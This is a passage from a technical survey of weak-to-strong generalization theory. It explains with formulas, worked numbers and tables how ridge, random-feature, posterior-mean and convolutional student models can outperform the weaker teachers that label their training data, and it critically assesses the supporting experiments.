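When γ_S = 2, the student's inputs span only half of the dimensions. Ridge regression puts no weight on the other half, so the student loses both the target and the noise in those dimensions.

Lowering the noise variance in the halving example to 0.8 makes the teacher's error 0.8. A student with almost no penalty has an error of 0.9, of which 0.5 comes from the half of the target it has lost and 0.4 from the teacher's noise in the half it has kept. Increasing λ_S to 1 reduces the student's error to about 0.755, slightly below the teacher's. The student outperforms its teacher for penalties between about 0.26 and 3.9. A smaller penalty removes too little noise to make up for the lost half, and a larger one shrinks the rest of the target too much.

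If the noise variance is 0.5, the band disappears and no penalty helps. In general an over-parameterised student can outperform its teacher only if

(λ_T* − λ_T)/√((1 + γ_T + λ_T)² − 4γ_T) > 1/(4γ_S − 1 − 4√(γ_S² − γ_S))

The published theorem misprints this condition with the inequality reversed, but the version above follows from the paper's error formula. For a teacher with γ_T < 1 and no penalty, the left-hand side is L_T. The right-hand side is about 0.745 at γ_S = 2 and approaches 1 as the student's labels become scarcer.

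Moniri and Hassani attribute the lower edge of the band to the information that an over-parameterised student loses. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, agree that the student loses information but argue that this is not always harmful. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the student can lose more of the teacher's noise than of the target, and can then outperform its teacher even without a penalty.

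### What the simulations show

Moniri and Hassani checked the formula with simulations in 500 dimensions, giving the teacher 2,000 true labels and averaging ten runs per setting. The differences between student and teacher closely matched the predictions across a grid of penalties.

In the first experiment, the student also had 2,000 labels and the noise variance was 1, so λ_T* was 0.25. Students outperformed teachers with penalties below this value, provided the students' own penalties were not too large, but never outperformed teachers with penalties above it. In the second experiment, the student had only 416 labels and the noise variance was 4, so λ_T* rose to 1. The formula then allows a gain only when λ_T is below about 0.33, so a student cannot outperform a teacher whose penalty is half of λ_T*.

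They also used the formula to plot the student's error against γ_T. If the teacher has no penalty, its error is highest when it has about as many examples as dimensions, and the student's error peaks there too. Giving the teacher its best penalty removes the peak, but then the student can't outperform the teacher.

### A penalty matched to the target

The second mechanism allows a student to outperform even an optimally tuned teacher. The student now uses weighted ridge regression, which penalises some directions less than others:

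β_S = argmin (1/n_S) Σ_j (⟨β_T, x_j⟩ − ⟨β, x_j⟩)² + λ_S‖Γ⁻¹β‖²

Moniri and Hassani choose the matrix Γ so that one direction is practically free of the penalty and all others are penalised as usual. They measure the quality of this choice by ζ, the absolute cosine of the angle between the free direction and β*. It is 1 if the free direction is the right one and 0 if it is irrelevant.

They prove that the weighting lowers the student's error by ζ² times a nonnegative quantity. In the halving example, the best teacher penalty is λ_T* = 0.5, which gives the teacher an error of 0.414. The table gives their formula's predictions for a student of this tuned teacher with unlimited labels.

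| ζ | Best λ_S | Student's error L_S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.407 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.348 |
| 1 | as large as possible | 0.172 |

With ζ = 1 and a very large penalty, the student keeps only the component of its teacher's estimate along β*. That component is 0.586 times as long as the target because the tuned teacher also underestimates the target. The student's error is (1 − 0.586)² = 0.172, which is the square of the teacher's error.

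In simulations with a tuned teacher, the student's advantage grew with ζ. Moniri and Hassani report that for small ζ the student never outperformed its teacher. But their formula gives some gain at every positive ζ if the student has more labels than dimensions and the penalty is small enough. At ζ = 0.5 this gain is less than 0.01, so it would be hard to see in a single run. With ζ = 0.8 or more, students also outperformed some over-regularised teachers, which ordinary ridge students cannot do.

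### Would a better-tuned teacher do as well?

In the halving example, the student reduces the error from 1 to 0.5, but giving the teacher the right penalty would have reduced it to 0.414. The student cannot match this because its fresh inputs contain no information about the directions in which the teacher's weights are least accurate. By chance, the teacher's training inputs vary less in some directions than in others, and label noise distorts the weights most in the directions where the inputs vary least. A penalty on the teacher shrinks the weights most in those directions, while the student shrinks them equally in all directions.

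When the target vector and the noise are both Gaussian, ridge regression with penalty λ_T* gives the average of all possible targets, weighted by their probability given the true labels. No other method that uses only those labels has a lower expected squared error, so no ridge student can do better. The first mechanism therefore corrects the errors of a badly trained teacher but cannot improve on a teacher trained well on the same labels.

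The student's correction is still useful when nobody can retrain the teacher, but retraining works better if the original data are available. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) fitted a second model to a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's predictions on the original inputs. With the right mixture, the second model came close to the best ridge predictor, even when the teacher's penalty was far too small or far too large. It is not a weak-to-strong student, however, because it is trained partly on true labels.

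The same researchers then studied the case in which only the teacher's predictions are available, in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026). They train an ordinary ridge student on fresh inputs and use the combination

(1 − ξ)·f_T + ξ·f_S

where the weight ξ can be any real number. When all directions have equal variance, the best combination improves on every ridge teacher except the optimally tuned one. Over-regularised teachers benefit because ξ can be negative. If the teacher has learned half of the target and the student a quarter, ξ = −2 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1, which is the whole target.

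Nobody can find the right ξ from the teacher's predictions alone, because those predictions would be the same whether the true function equalled the teacher's (where ξ = 0 is best) or the student's (where ξ = 1 is best). This argument also applies to Moniri and Hassani's student, so whoever chooses λ_S needs some true labels, or knowledge of how the teacher was trained, to tell whether shrinking will help. Dang and colleagues prove that a separate set of labelled examples is enough to estimate ξ, and that the size of this set need not grow with the dimension.

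The finding that no ridge student can improve on a tuned teacher depends on equal variances. With unequal variances, a single penalty cannot suit every direction. Wu and colleagues later found random feature models in which a ridge student's error falls faster than the best rate its teacher can reach.

### Where the favoured direction comes from

The second mechanism depends on knowing something about the target before the teacher labels anything. A random direction in 500 dimensions is practically useless, with a ζ of typically about 0.04. Moniri and Hassani suggest that the student could get a better direction from an architecture suited to the task or from pre-training. Their third result concerns a two-layer student that has already learned part of the task. Learning the weighting from the training data would avoid the need for prior knowledge, but *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization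 in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) left open how to do this well enough to outperform an ordinary penalty when a model has more dimensions than examples.

A teacher could also use the favoured direction. With ζ = 1 and a very large weighted penalty, it would estimate only one number from its n_T true labels, and its error would tend to zero as n_T grew. When the teacher uses an ordinary penalty instead, its student's error stays at 0.172.

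## Averaging over possible teachers: variance and the posterior mean (2025)

A teacher that learns from a small random sample makes some errors only because of the particular examples in that sample. Moniri and Hassani's ridge students reduced these errors by shrinking everything the teacher had learned, including the target. If a student could learn the average of all the teachers it might have had, the errors specific to each sample would cancel, leaving the target.

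Suppose the true value at some input is 10, and three equally likely training samples would lead the teacher to predict 7, 8 or 12. The squared errors are 9, 4 and 4, so the teacher's expected squared error is 5.67. The average prediction is 9, and its squared error of 1 is the teacher's squared bias. The remaining 4.67 is the variance, the mean squared distance of the three predictions from 9. A student that predicts 9 whichever teacher it has therefore has a squared error of 1, because it has the teacher's bias but no variance.

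### The posterior-mean teacher

Xu and colleagues built a theory on this idea, which they first posted in May 2025 as *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat both models as random. The teacher's weights W depend on its training sample, and the student's weights W′ depend on W, on the student's inputs and on chance in its training. Given a trained student, one can then ask which teachers could have produced it and how probable each one is. The posterior-mean teacher is the average prediction of these teachers, weighted by their probabilities:

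f̄_T(x) = E[f_W(x) | W′]

How much this averages out depends on how much can be inferred about the teacher from the student. If the student in the example always predicts 9, nothing can be inferred, and the posterior mean is the average of all three teachers. If it copies its teacher, only one teacher could have produced it, and the posterior mean is that teacher. An intermediate student might predict 7.5 after learning from either of the first two teachers and 12 after learning from the third, in which case the posterior mean is also 7.5 or 12.

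For squared error, the main result starts from the same expansion as the misfit theorem:

L_S = L_T − misfit + 2E[(f_T − f_S)(f − f_S)]

Charikar and colleagues assumed that the student's set of functions is convex and contains the target, which ensures that the last term is never positive. Xu and colleagues instead average the whole equation over teachers. With the student held fixed, only f_T varies in the last term, so its posterior mean f̄_T can replace it. If the student equals its posterior-mean teacher, the term is zero, and

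E[L_T] − E[L_S] = E[misfit]

This step needs no convexity, and the student need not be able to express the target. If the student only comes close to its posterior-mean teacher, the gain is at least the expected misfit minus

ε = 2√(E[L_S] · E[(f_S − f̄_T)²])

In the example, the student that always predicts 9 has an expected misfit of 4.67, and its error is lower than the teacher's by the same amount. The intermediate student has a misfit of 0.17 and an error of 5.5, which is also 0.17 lower than the teacher's. The copying student also equals its posterior-mean teacher, but its misfit and gain are both zero. A student that matches the posterior mean therefore improves on its teacher only if it has also lost some information about which teacher it had.

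### A larger student in ridge regression

Xu and colleagues then look for a case in which a large student approaches its posterior-mean teacher without copying. Their example has these conditions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with d independent coordinates of variance 1/d.
- The teacher is linear, and its weight vector is Gaussian with mean m and variance B in every coordinate. The length of m stays bounded as d grows.
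- The student is a linear random feature network. It trains its output weights by ridge regression with a fixed penalty.
- The student has n labels, and n/d tends to a number γ between 0 and 1, so there are fewer labels than dimensions.
- The student's width divided by d tends to infinity.

Under these conditions the expected misfit tends to B(1 − γ) and ε tends to zero, so the student outperforms its teacher by B(1 − γ) on average. For B = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the gain is 0.3.

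Once the student has more units than the input has dimensions, it can express every linear function, and extra width only weakens the effect of the fixed penalty. In the infinite-width limit, the student fits its labels exactly. It then copies the teacher in the share γ of dimensions that its training inputs span and predicts zero in the rest. According to Xu and colleagues, extra size makes a gain easier to observe but does not necessarily give the largest one.

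The conditions also make the teacher very inaccurate. Because m has bounded length and each coordinate has variance 1/d, the average teacher's output shrinks to zero as d grows, leaving only noise. If the target is fixed and has a mean square of 1, the teacher's error tends to 1 + B and the student's to 1 + γB. With the numbers above, these are 1.5 and 1.2, both worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The student improves on the teacher by repeating less of the noise, without learning anything about the target.

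This explains an apparent conflict with Zeinalpour and Najafi, who state that a student cannot gain without a ridge penalty when all directions have equal variance. They reason that such a student loses the target and the teacher's error in equal proportion. For a linear target, its average error is

L_S = γ · L_T + (1 − γ)

which is below L_T only if L_T is above 1. Their statement therefore holds except for teachers that are worse than the zero predictor, and the teachers in Xu and colleagues' example are of this kind.

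### Cross-entropy and confident students

For classification, the theory uses the KL divergence and a different kind of average. It averages the teachers' log-probabilities, converts the results back to probabilities, and rescales them to add up to 1. With two classes, if two teachers give one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this average is 0.75, while the ordinary mean is 0.7.

Let p be the teacher's probabilities and q the student's. Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ p_i log q_i, and reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions, giving −Σ q_i log p_i. The bound on the student's expected cross-entropy against the truth is then

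student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − reverse cross-entropy between teacher and student + entropy of the student's predictions + ε

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0.67 for a 60/40 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 prediction. Lower entropy reduces the right-hand side, so Xu and colleagues predict that confident students will gain more. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that rewarding confidence helped their language models. But the inequality does not prove Xu and colleagues' prediction, because making a student more confident also changes the reverse cross-entropy and ε.

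Reverse cross-entropy also responds differently to an unsure teacher. If the teacher gives one of two classes a probability of 0.51, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also predicts 0.51. Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability, so it is lowest when the student predicts 1. Xu and colleagues prove for two classes that moving all labels towards 50% leaves the best student under reverse cross-entropy unchanged, provided the labels stay on the same side of 50%. An uncertain label still has less influence during training, because the size of the gradient is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the teacher's probability for the favoured class. This is 0.04 for a label of 0.51 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99.

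### Experiments with language models

Xu and colleagues tested these ideas on pre-trained models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families, training all the weights. To approximate the posterior mean, they fine-tuned several copies of one teacher on separate parts of a dataset and averaged their predictions. For the Amazon product reviews, they used five parts of 10,000 reviews, each split equally between teacher and student. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, mainly because their variance was lower.

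This experiment supports averaging, but it does not test whether a student trained by one teacher approaches the average by itself. Five teachers together have also seen five times as many true labels as one. Larger students mostly had lower bias, and bias was much greater than variance, so a reduction in variance cannot be the main reason they did better. However, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student had a higher loss on the reviews than the 7-billion-parameter one.

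They also compared training losses. "Adaptive" in the table is their own method, which applies reverse cross-entropy to the teacher's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. "Symmetric" is an older method that adds the two losses. The numbers are the students' test accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Teacher → student | Ordinary | Reverse | Adaptive | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
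| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| Amazon Polarity | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 95.90 | 96.30 | 96.70 | 96.50 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet → ViT-B/8 | 66.68 | 54.63 | 70.03 | 68.42 |

On the reward-modelling datasets, reverse cross-entropy alone did better than ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on HH-RLHF, but for only one of six on CAI-Harmless. It did far worse on ImageNet, which has many classes, so the two-class theorem does not apply. When the researchers moved the labels of two-class tasks very close to 50%, students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy fell quickly.

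The mixed losses did best overall, but their advantage was sometimes less than a tenth of a percentage point. The adaptive results are also the best of four settings, and the symmetric results the best of five, while ordinary cross-entropy had no setting to choose. This selection is less likely to explain the gains of two to three points on HH-RLHF and ImageNet.

### Features that teacher and student do not share

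In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one way a student can remove variance with only one teacher. Their example is recognising the make of a car. The teacher uses the car's overall design and the student uses the logo, either of which is enough to identify the make. The teacher has learned from a few noisy labels, so it gets some designs wrong. These mistakes are almost unrelated to logos, so for the student they act like random label noise, which averages out over many cars.

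In the model, each network has fixed features that occupy a limited number of dimensions, called its intrinsic dimension. The teacher has d_T dimensions and fits n_T true labels with noise of variance σ². The student has d_S dimensions and fits n_S of the teacher's labels. Neither uses a ridge penalty. The overlap d_∩ is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature spaces, which is simply the number of shared dimensions when all the others are at right angles. For Gaussian features, the variances are

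teacher: σ² · d_T / (n_T − d_T − 1)

student: σ² · [d_∩ + (d_S/n_S)(d_T − d_∩)] / (n_T − d_T − 1)

The student reproduces the teacher's error exactly in the dimensions they share, however many labels it is trained on. The rest of the teacher's error is independent of the student's features, so it acts as label noise. Least squares with d_S features and n_S examples fits a fraction d_S/n_S of this noise, so the student's predictions contain less of it as n_S grows.

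Dong and colleagues used d_T = 200 and d_S = 100 in their simulations. The table gives the formula's value for the share of the teacher's variance that the student keeps.

| Overlap d_∩ | n_S = 500 | n_S = 2,000 | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| 90 | 56% | 48% | 45% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 50% |

For σ² = 0.01 and n_T = 401, the teacher's variance is 0.01. With n_S = 2,000 labels, the student's variance is about 0.001 if the overlap is 10 and 0.005 if it is 90. The formula gives the error on the inputs the student trained on. For new inputs, d_S/n_S becomes d_S/(n_S − d_S − 1), which is only slightly larger with this many labels.

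The student's bias can be as large as the teacher's bias plus the error of the best function the student's features can express. The theory therefore concerns cases where both models could fit the task well and label noise causes most of the teacher's error. Wu and colleagues later found a similar advantage in scaling laws. When most of the teacher's error is variance, a student can always improve on the rate at which the teacher learns.

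The simulations followed the formula closely. With an overlap of 10, a student with enough labels outperformed its teacher. For moderate n_T, it also outperformed the same student model trained directly on the teacher's n_T true labels. With an overlap of 90, the student outperformed only its teacher. When the researchers lowered the noise variance to 0.0004, about the same as the errors from imperfect features, the student sometimes failed to outperform its teacher.

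The evidence from real images is weaker. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet teachers and a CLIP student, all pre-trained vision models, to estimate people's ages from photographs. They found a higher PGR when the overlap was small relative to the teacher's dimension. But the networks had different numbers of features, so the researchers matched the two feature spaces with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. A random rotation removes any relation between the spaces, so the result depends only on their sizes. CLIP had an intrinsic dimension of 443, ResNet18 had one of 194, and the smaller network had 512 features. Two unrelated spaces would give an overlap of 443 × 194/512, or about 168, which is the value they report. The same calculation for ResNet50 gives 301, which also matches the reported value. A second experiment, which avoids this problem, found that adding noise to the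 teacher's training labels raised the PGR, as one would expect if the student mainly removes variance.

The formula does not require pre-training, but it also does not explain why a larger student would do better. If a larger student has all of the teacher's features plus others, d_∩ equals d_T and the student keeps all of the variance. The overlap cannot be zero if both models can express the target, because the target is then a direction they share.

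### How a student can approach an average it never observes

Every student in these theories learns from one teacher. The errors that would have changed with a different training sample cannot be identified from that teacher's labels alone, so only the student's features or training rule can separate them from what the average teacher would predict. Zeinalpour and Najafi illustrate this with a student that has the same features as its teacher and is trained without a penalty. Its weight vector is just the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space spanned by the student's inputs.

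In Xu and colleagues' ridge example, the student approaches the posterior mean because it predicts zero in unseen directions, where the average teacher is also close to zero. The result changes if the average teacher is accurate in those directions. Suppose the average teacher equals the target, which has a mean square of 1, and B = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 as before. The teacher's error is then 0.5. The posterior-mean teacher would predict correctly in the unseen directions and have an error of 0.2, but the student still predicts zero there and has an error of 0.8.

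Dong and colleagues' student averages over inputs instead of over teachers. This works with a single teacher because the teacher's error varies from input to input in a way that the student's features cannot fit. More inputs bring the student closer to the average teacher, but only in the dimensions it does not share with its own teacher. It keeps that teacher's particular errors in the shared dimensions.

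Early stopping is a third way for a student to outperform its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette trained students on up to 32 independently drawn random feature teachers per setting. The students' error curves were indistinguishable before the best stopping time and separated afterwards, when each student began to copy its own teacher's random errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?*, a 2026 analysis of linear regression, similarly attributes a student's gain to stopping before it has learned the teacher's noise in minor directions.

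Early stopping does not separate random errors from those that every possible teacher would share. The student therefore comes close to the average teacher only when most of the variation between teachers lies in directions the student learns slowly, and the average teacher has only a small component in those directions.

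## Students that train their hidden layer (October 2025 onwards)

In the proofs so far without pre-training, such as those of Medvedev and colleagues and the ridge results of Moniri and Hassani, the student's features are fixed and training only sets the weight on each one. Real networks also change their features during training, which makes the loss non-convex. How fast the student learns one pattern can then depend on what it has already learned, so fixed kernel eigenvalues no longer describe its progress.

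In October 2025, Oh and colleagues published a proof of weak-to-strong generalisation for a student that starts from random weights and trains only its hidden layer. They presented it at NeurIPS that year. The student's output weights stay fixed, whereas a random feature network fixes the hidden layer and trains the output weights.

### Inputs with an easy and a hard signal

Each input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and consists of three patches in random order. Two patches carry information about the class, and the third is Gaussian noise. The patches represent parts of an image, such as the face, tail and grass in a picture of a dog. The tail may be harder to learn because it is small or often out of view.

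The easy signal is a vector μ_1 in one class and μ_−1 in the other. The hard signal is also a vector, ν_1 or ν_−1 depending on the class, but its sign is random, so an input of class +1 can contain either ν_1 or −ν_1. All four vectors are orthogonal to each other and to the noise.

| Type of input | Share | Informative patches in class +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | p_e | μ_1 twice |
| Both-signal | p_b | μ_1 once, and ν_1 or −ν_1 |
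| Hard-only | p_h | two patches, each ν_1 or −ν_1 |

The teacher is a linear convolutional network. It applies one weight vector w to every patch, adds up the results, and predicts the sign of the total. If a patch ν_1 adds 0.2 to this total, then −ν_1 subtracts 0.2, although both belong to the same class. So no choice of w can use the hard signal, and every linear teacher is wrong on half of the hard-only inputs. With enough true labels, the teacher learns the easy signal and classifies the other two types of input almost perfectly. Its total error is then about p_h/2, the lowest a linear network can reach.

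The student has m filters for each class and applies each of them to every patch:

f_S(X) = (1/m) Σ_r Σ_p [σ(⟨w_{1,r}, x_p⟩) − σ(⟨w_{−1,r}, x_p⟩)]

Here σ is the ReLU, r is the number of filters and p is the number of patches. A filter pointing along ν_1 responds to ν_1 but not to −ν_1, and a filter pointing along −ν_1 does the opposite, so together they detect the hard signal whatever its sign. Two filters per class, μ_s + ν_s and μ_s − ν_s for class s, are enough to classify every input correctly.

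The student can also reproduce the teacher exactly, because z = σ(z) − σ(−z). The misfit theorem therefore does not guarantee a gain, and any improvement has to come from how the student trains.

### How the student learns a signal its teacher cannot use

The student receives only the teacher's predicted classes as labels. Half of these are wrong on hard-only inputs, so on average they don't help the student learn the hard signal there. On inputs with both signals, the teacher uses the easy patch to predict the right class, so the hard patch is also paired with the right label. The student can learn the hard signal from these inputs and then recognise it where the easy signal is missing.

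Shin, Cooper and Sala had already proposed this explanation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They define overlap density as the share of inputs that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. Oh and colleagues show how gradient descent can exploit such inputs.

At the start, about half of the student's filters for class s lean slightly towards ν_s and the other half towards −ν_s. A ReLU filter learns only from patches that activate it, so the first half learns from ν_s patches, the second half learns from −ν_s patches, and each filter grows in the direction it already leaned. The teacher has only one weight vector, so its updates from ν_s and −ν_s patches cancel. The theorem also requires very small starting weights, and the growth during training soon exceeds them.

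For a filter that leans towards ν_s, each training step changes ⟨w, ν_s⟩ in proportion to

‖ν‖² · (Σ g_i over ν_s patches with correct labels − Σ g_i over ν_s patches with wrong labels)

The factor g_i is the influence of example i on the gradient. Under the logistic loss it is 1/(1 + exp(ŷ_i f_S(X_i))), where ŷ_i is the teacher's label. It is near 0 when the student confidently agrees with that label and near 1 when it confidently disagrees. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the hard signal grows as long as the g_i stay similar, which depends on the amount of data.

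### Few labels: benign or harmful overfitting

Each example has its own noise patch, with a squared length of about σ_p²d, where σ_p² is the noise variance in each of the d dimensions. Oh and colleagues call the regime data-scarce when the student fits its n labels mainly by memorising these patches. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this regime applies when σ_p²d is larger than n(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖², the combined contribution of the easy signal from all the examples.

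The student memorises right and wrong labels equally well, so the g_i stay similar. The hard-only labels then cancel, and the weight on the hard signal grows in proportion to n·p_b. By the end of training, the student has fitted every label, including the wrong ones.

On a new hard-only input, the hard signal contributes a part of the score proportional to n·p_b·‖ν‖². The memorised noise adds a random part. Each of the n stored patches overlaps with the new noise patch by roughly σ_p²√d, with a random sign, so together they contribute about √n·σ_p²√d. Dividing the two parts and squaring gives

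n · p_b² · ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ_p⁴ d)

This ratio determines the outcome in the theorem, as the ratio of survival to contamination does in Wu and Sahai's linear model of benign overfitting.

If the ratio is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign, and with high probability the student's error on new inputs is at most

(p_e + p_b) · exp(−n(2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ_p⁴d)) + p_h · exp(−n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(Cσ_p⁴d))

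where C is another constant. The first term covers inputs with an easy signal and the second covers hard-only inputs. Doubling the number of labels squares both exponential factors. Since p_b enters the ratio as a square, halving the share of both-signal inputs means that the student needs four times as many labels.

If the ratio is below a smaller constant, the student's error is at least 0.12·p_h. Oh and colleagues call this harmful overfitting, but the student could still improve on its teacher under this bound. The teacher's error is about 0.5·p_h, so a student with an error of 0.12·p_h would have about a quarter of the teacher's error.

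The simulations used 2,000 dimensions, σ_p = 0.1, ‖μ‖ = 0.4 and ‖ν‖ = 0.35, with p_e = 0.4 and p_b = p_h = 0.3. A noise patch then has a squared length of about 20, compared with 0.16 for the easy signal and 0.12 for the hard one. The denominator of the ratio is 0.2 and p_b²‖ν‖⁴ is 0.00135, so the ratio is 0.00675·n. The teacher, trained on 5,000 true labels, was 85.1% accurate, close to the predicted 1 − p_h/2 = 85%.

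| Student's labels n | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fits all its labels, but test accuracy stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Test accuracy rises above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Test accuracy becomes almost perfect, then falls with further training |

### Many labels: correcting the teacher, then copying it

In the data-abundant regime, where n·p_b·‖ν‖² is well above σ_p²d, the student learns the signals before it has memorised much noise. At first its predictions are close to even between the two labels on every example, so all the g_i are near 1/2 and the correct labels, which are the majority, determine what it learns.

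Oh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, there is then an early stopping time at which the student predicts the true class of every training input, including those the teacher mislabelled. Its error on new inputs obeys the same kind of bound as under benign overfitting. In the simulation with 20,000 labels, the student agreed with its training labels at this point at a rate about equal to the teacher's accuracy, as expected if it was rejecting the teacher's mistakes.

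Half of the labels on hard-only inputs are wrong. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's theorem on label noise requires a smaller share of wrong labels in every cluster of similar inputs. The student can still correct the wrong labels because it learns the hard signal from other inputs, which are labelled correctly.

With further training, accuracy fell to the teacher's level or below. Oh and colleagues explain this decline through the g_i but do not prove it. Suppose that the student's score favours the true class by 2 on hard-only inputs. A correct label then has an influence of 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88, about seven times as much. The both-signal inputs no longer offset the wrong labels, because the easy signal alone already classifies them confidently and their g_i are close to zero, so the student starts to unlearn the hard signal.

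The teacher's mistakes also follow a rule. If the two hard patches of an input have opposite signs, they cancel in the teacher's score, and the label depends only on the inner product of w with the noise patch, which is a fixed linear function of the input. Given enough examples, a student that keeps reducing its training loss can learn this function too, much as in the copying baseline.

### How closely the experiments match the theorems

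The simulations do not meet the conditions of the proof. The theorems require the dimension to exceed a multiple of the square of the teacher's sample size. For 5,000 examples that square is 25 million, but the simulations had 2,000 dimensions. The theorems also require p_b to be several times p_h, but the two were equal in the simulations.

The simulations do not quite match the theoretical boundaries between the regimes either. If constants and logarithms are ignored, the data-scarce regime would end at about 114 labels and the data-abundant one would begin at about 540. But Oh and colleagues count the run with 2,000 labels as data-scarce, because its training accuracy at first rose faster than its test accuracy. The simulations therefore suggest that the three outcomes are more common than the theorems guarantee, but they do not test where the proven boundaries lie.

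With these settings, the ratio reaches 1 only at about 148 labels, after the data-scarce regime has ended. In higher dimensions, benign overfitting could occur within that regime. If the same amount of noise were spread over 50,000 dimensions, different noise patches would overlap less, and the ratio would reach 1 at only six labels.

A second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The researchers dimmed the digits 4–9 to 2% of their brightness, which made them the hard signal, and replaced the border of each image with noise. They then joined pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to tell whether a pair was even or odd. The teacher was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a deeper convolutional network. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

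| Student's labels | Teacher | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points across runs, so the decline after 1,500 labels could be due to chance. This teacher also has a ReLU layer, so unlike the linear teacher, it could use the hard signal.

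### Overlap density in real data

Shin and colleagues' own theorem adapts the expansion argument of Lang and colleagues. The correctly labelled overlap inputs are now the good inputs, and the mislabelled hard-only inputs are their bad neighbours. Let ε be the teacher's error on the hard-only inputs of one class and c the expansion constant. If the student agrees with the teacher on the good inputs and is robust there, then

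student's error on hard-only inputs ≤ its disagreement with the teacher on hard-only inputs + ε − 2cε

If the teacher is wrong on 40% of these inputs, the student disagrees with it on 40%, and c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 8%. The overlap density does not appear in this bound. Shin and colleagues argue separately that the student can learn hard patterns only from overlap inputs, so the number of those inputs limits what it learns. Oh and colleagues' ratio expresses this dependence explicitly, at least for their model.

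The two patterns are not marked in real data, so Shin and colleagues had to estimate which inputs contain both. They first treated the inputs on which the teacher was least confident as hard-only. They then counted a remaining input as an overlap input if its features had a large inner product with those of at least one hard-only input.

They then built training sets with different proportions of overlap inputs. On 19 language datasets, the teacher was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. On nine other datasets, the teacher was a statistical model that combined several crude labelling rules, and the student was a four-layer network. Student accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlap. With little overlap, students could do worse than their teachers. In the most favourable cases, students were almost as accurate as one trained on true labels.

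This evidence is confounded. The inputs without overlap include those on which the teacher was least confident, so a higher proportion of overlap probably also means fewer wrong labels, which alone might explain why students improve. The language experiments also provide little evidence about feature learning, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of Llama's pre-trained layers.

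Shin and colleagues separated the effects better in a synthetic experiment. They kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only training inputs and added overlap inputs five at a time. The teacher had no access to the hard features. As the overlap grew, the student improved on its teacher mainly on hard-only test inputs, where the teacher performed at chance. On easy-only inputs, the student started worse than the teacher because of the wrong labels in its training set, then caught up. Cleaner labels alone would not produce this pattern, since a student must learn the hard features to classify hard-only inputs.

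Overlap could also guide the choice of data. Shin and colleagues tested an algorithm that samples from several sources, estimates the overlap in each, and increasingly draws from the one with the most. When 90% of the inputs in one source had overlap and 10% in the other, the algorithm produced better students than random sampling on Amazon Polarity and DREAM. They do not expect it to work where overlap is rare or hard to detect.

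### An advantage of architecture rather than size

The convolutional student's advantage is its non-linearity. Two filters per class can express a perfect classifier. The theorem requires more only so that the random initialisation includes filters that lean in each direction, and the required number grows logarithmically with the number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore list this result among those that rely on an asymmetry between teacher and student.

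According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Geng, Hansen and Li's *Weak-to-strong generalization is nearly inevitable (in linear models)* (2026) shows that linear students can also gain from logistic training that stops before convergence. A simple case with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ shows how stopping early can help. The first gradient step takes a linear student from zero to a multiple of Σw_T, where w_T is the teacher's weight vector. This gives more relative weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most, as early stopping does under squared error. The step cannot give the student a component along a signal if w_T has none and the inputs' variation in that direction is independent of their variation in the others. By contrast, Oh and colleagues' student can learn a signal that is useless to its teacher.

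The student can learn which hard signal belongs to which class only because some inputs contain both signals. If there were no such inputs (p_b = 0), no amount of data would be enough. The requirement that p_b be several times p_h also limits the possible gain. If p_b had to be ten times p_h, at most one input in eleven could be hard-only, and the teacher's error would be at most about 4.5%. The theorems therefore describe how a student corrects the remaining errors of a teacher that is already fairly accurate.

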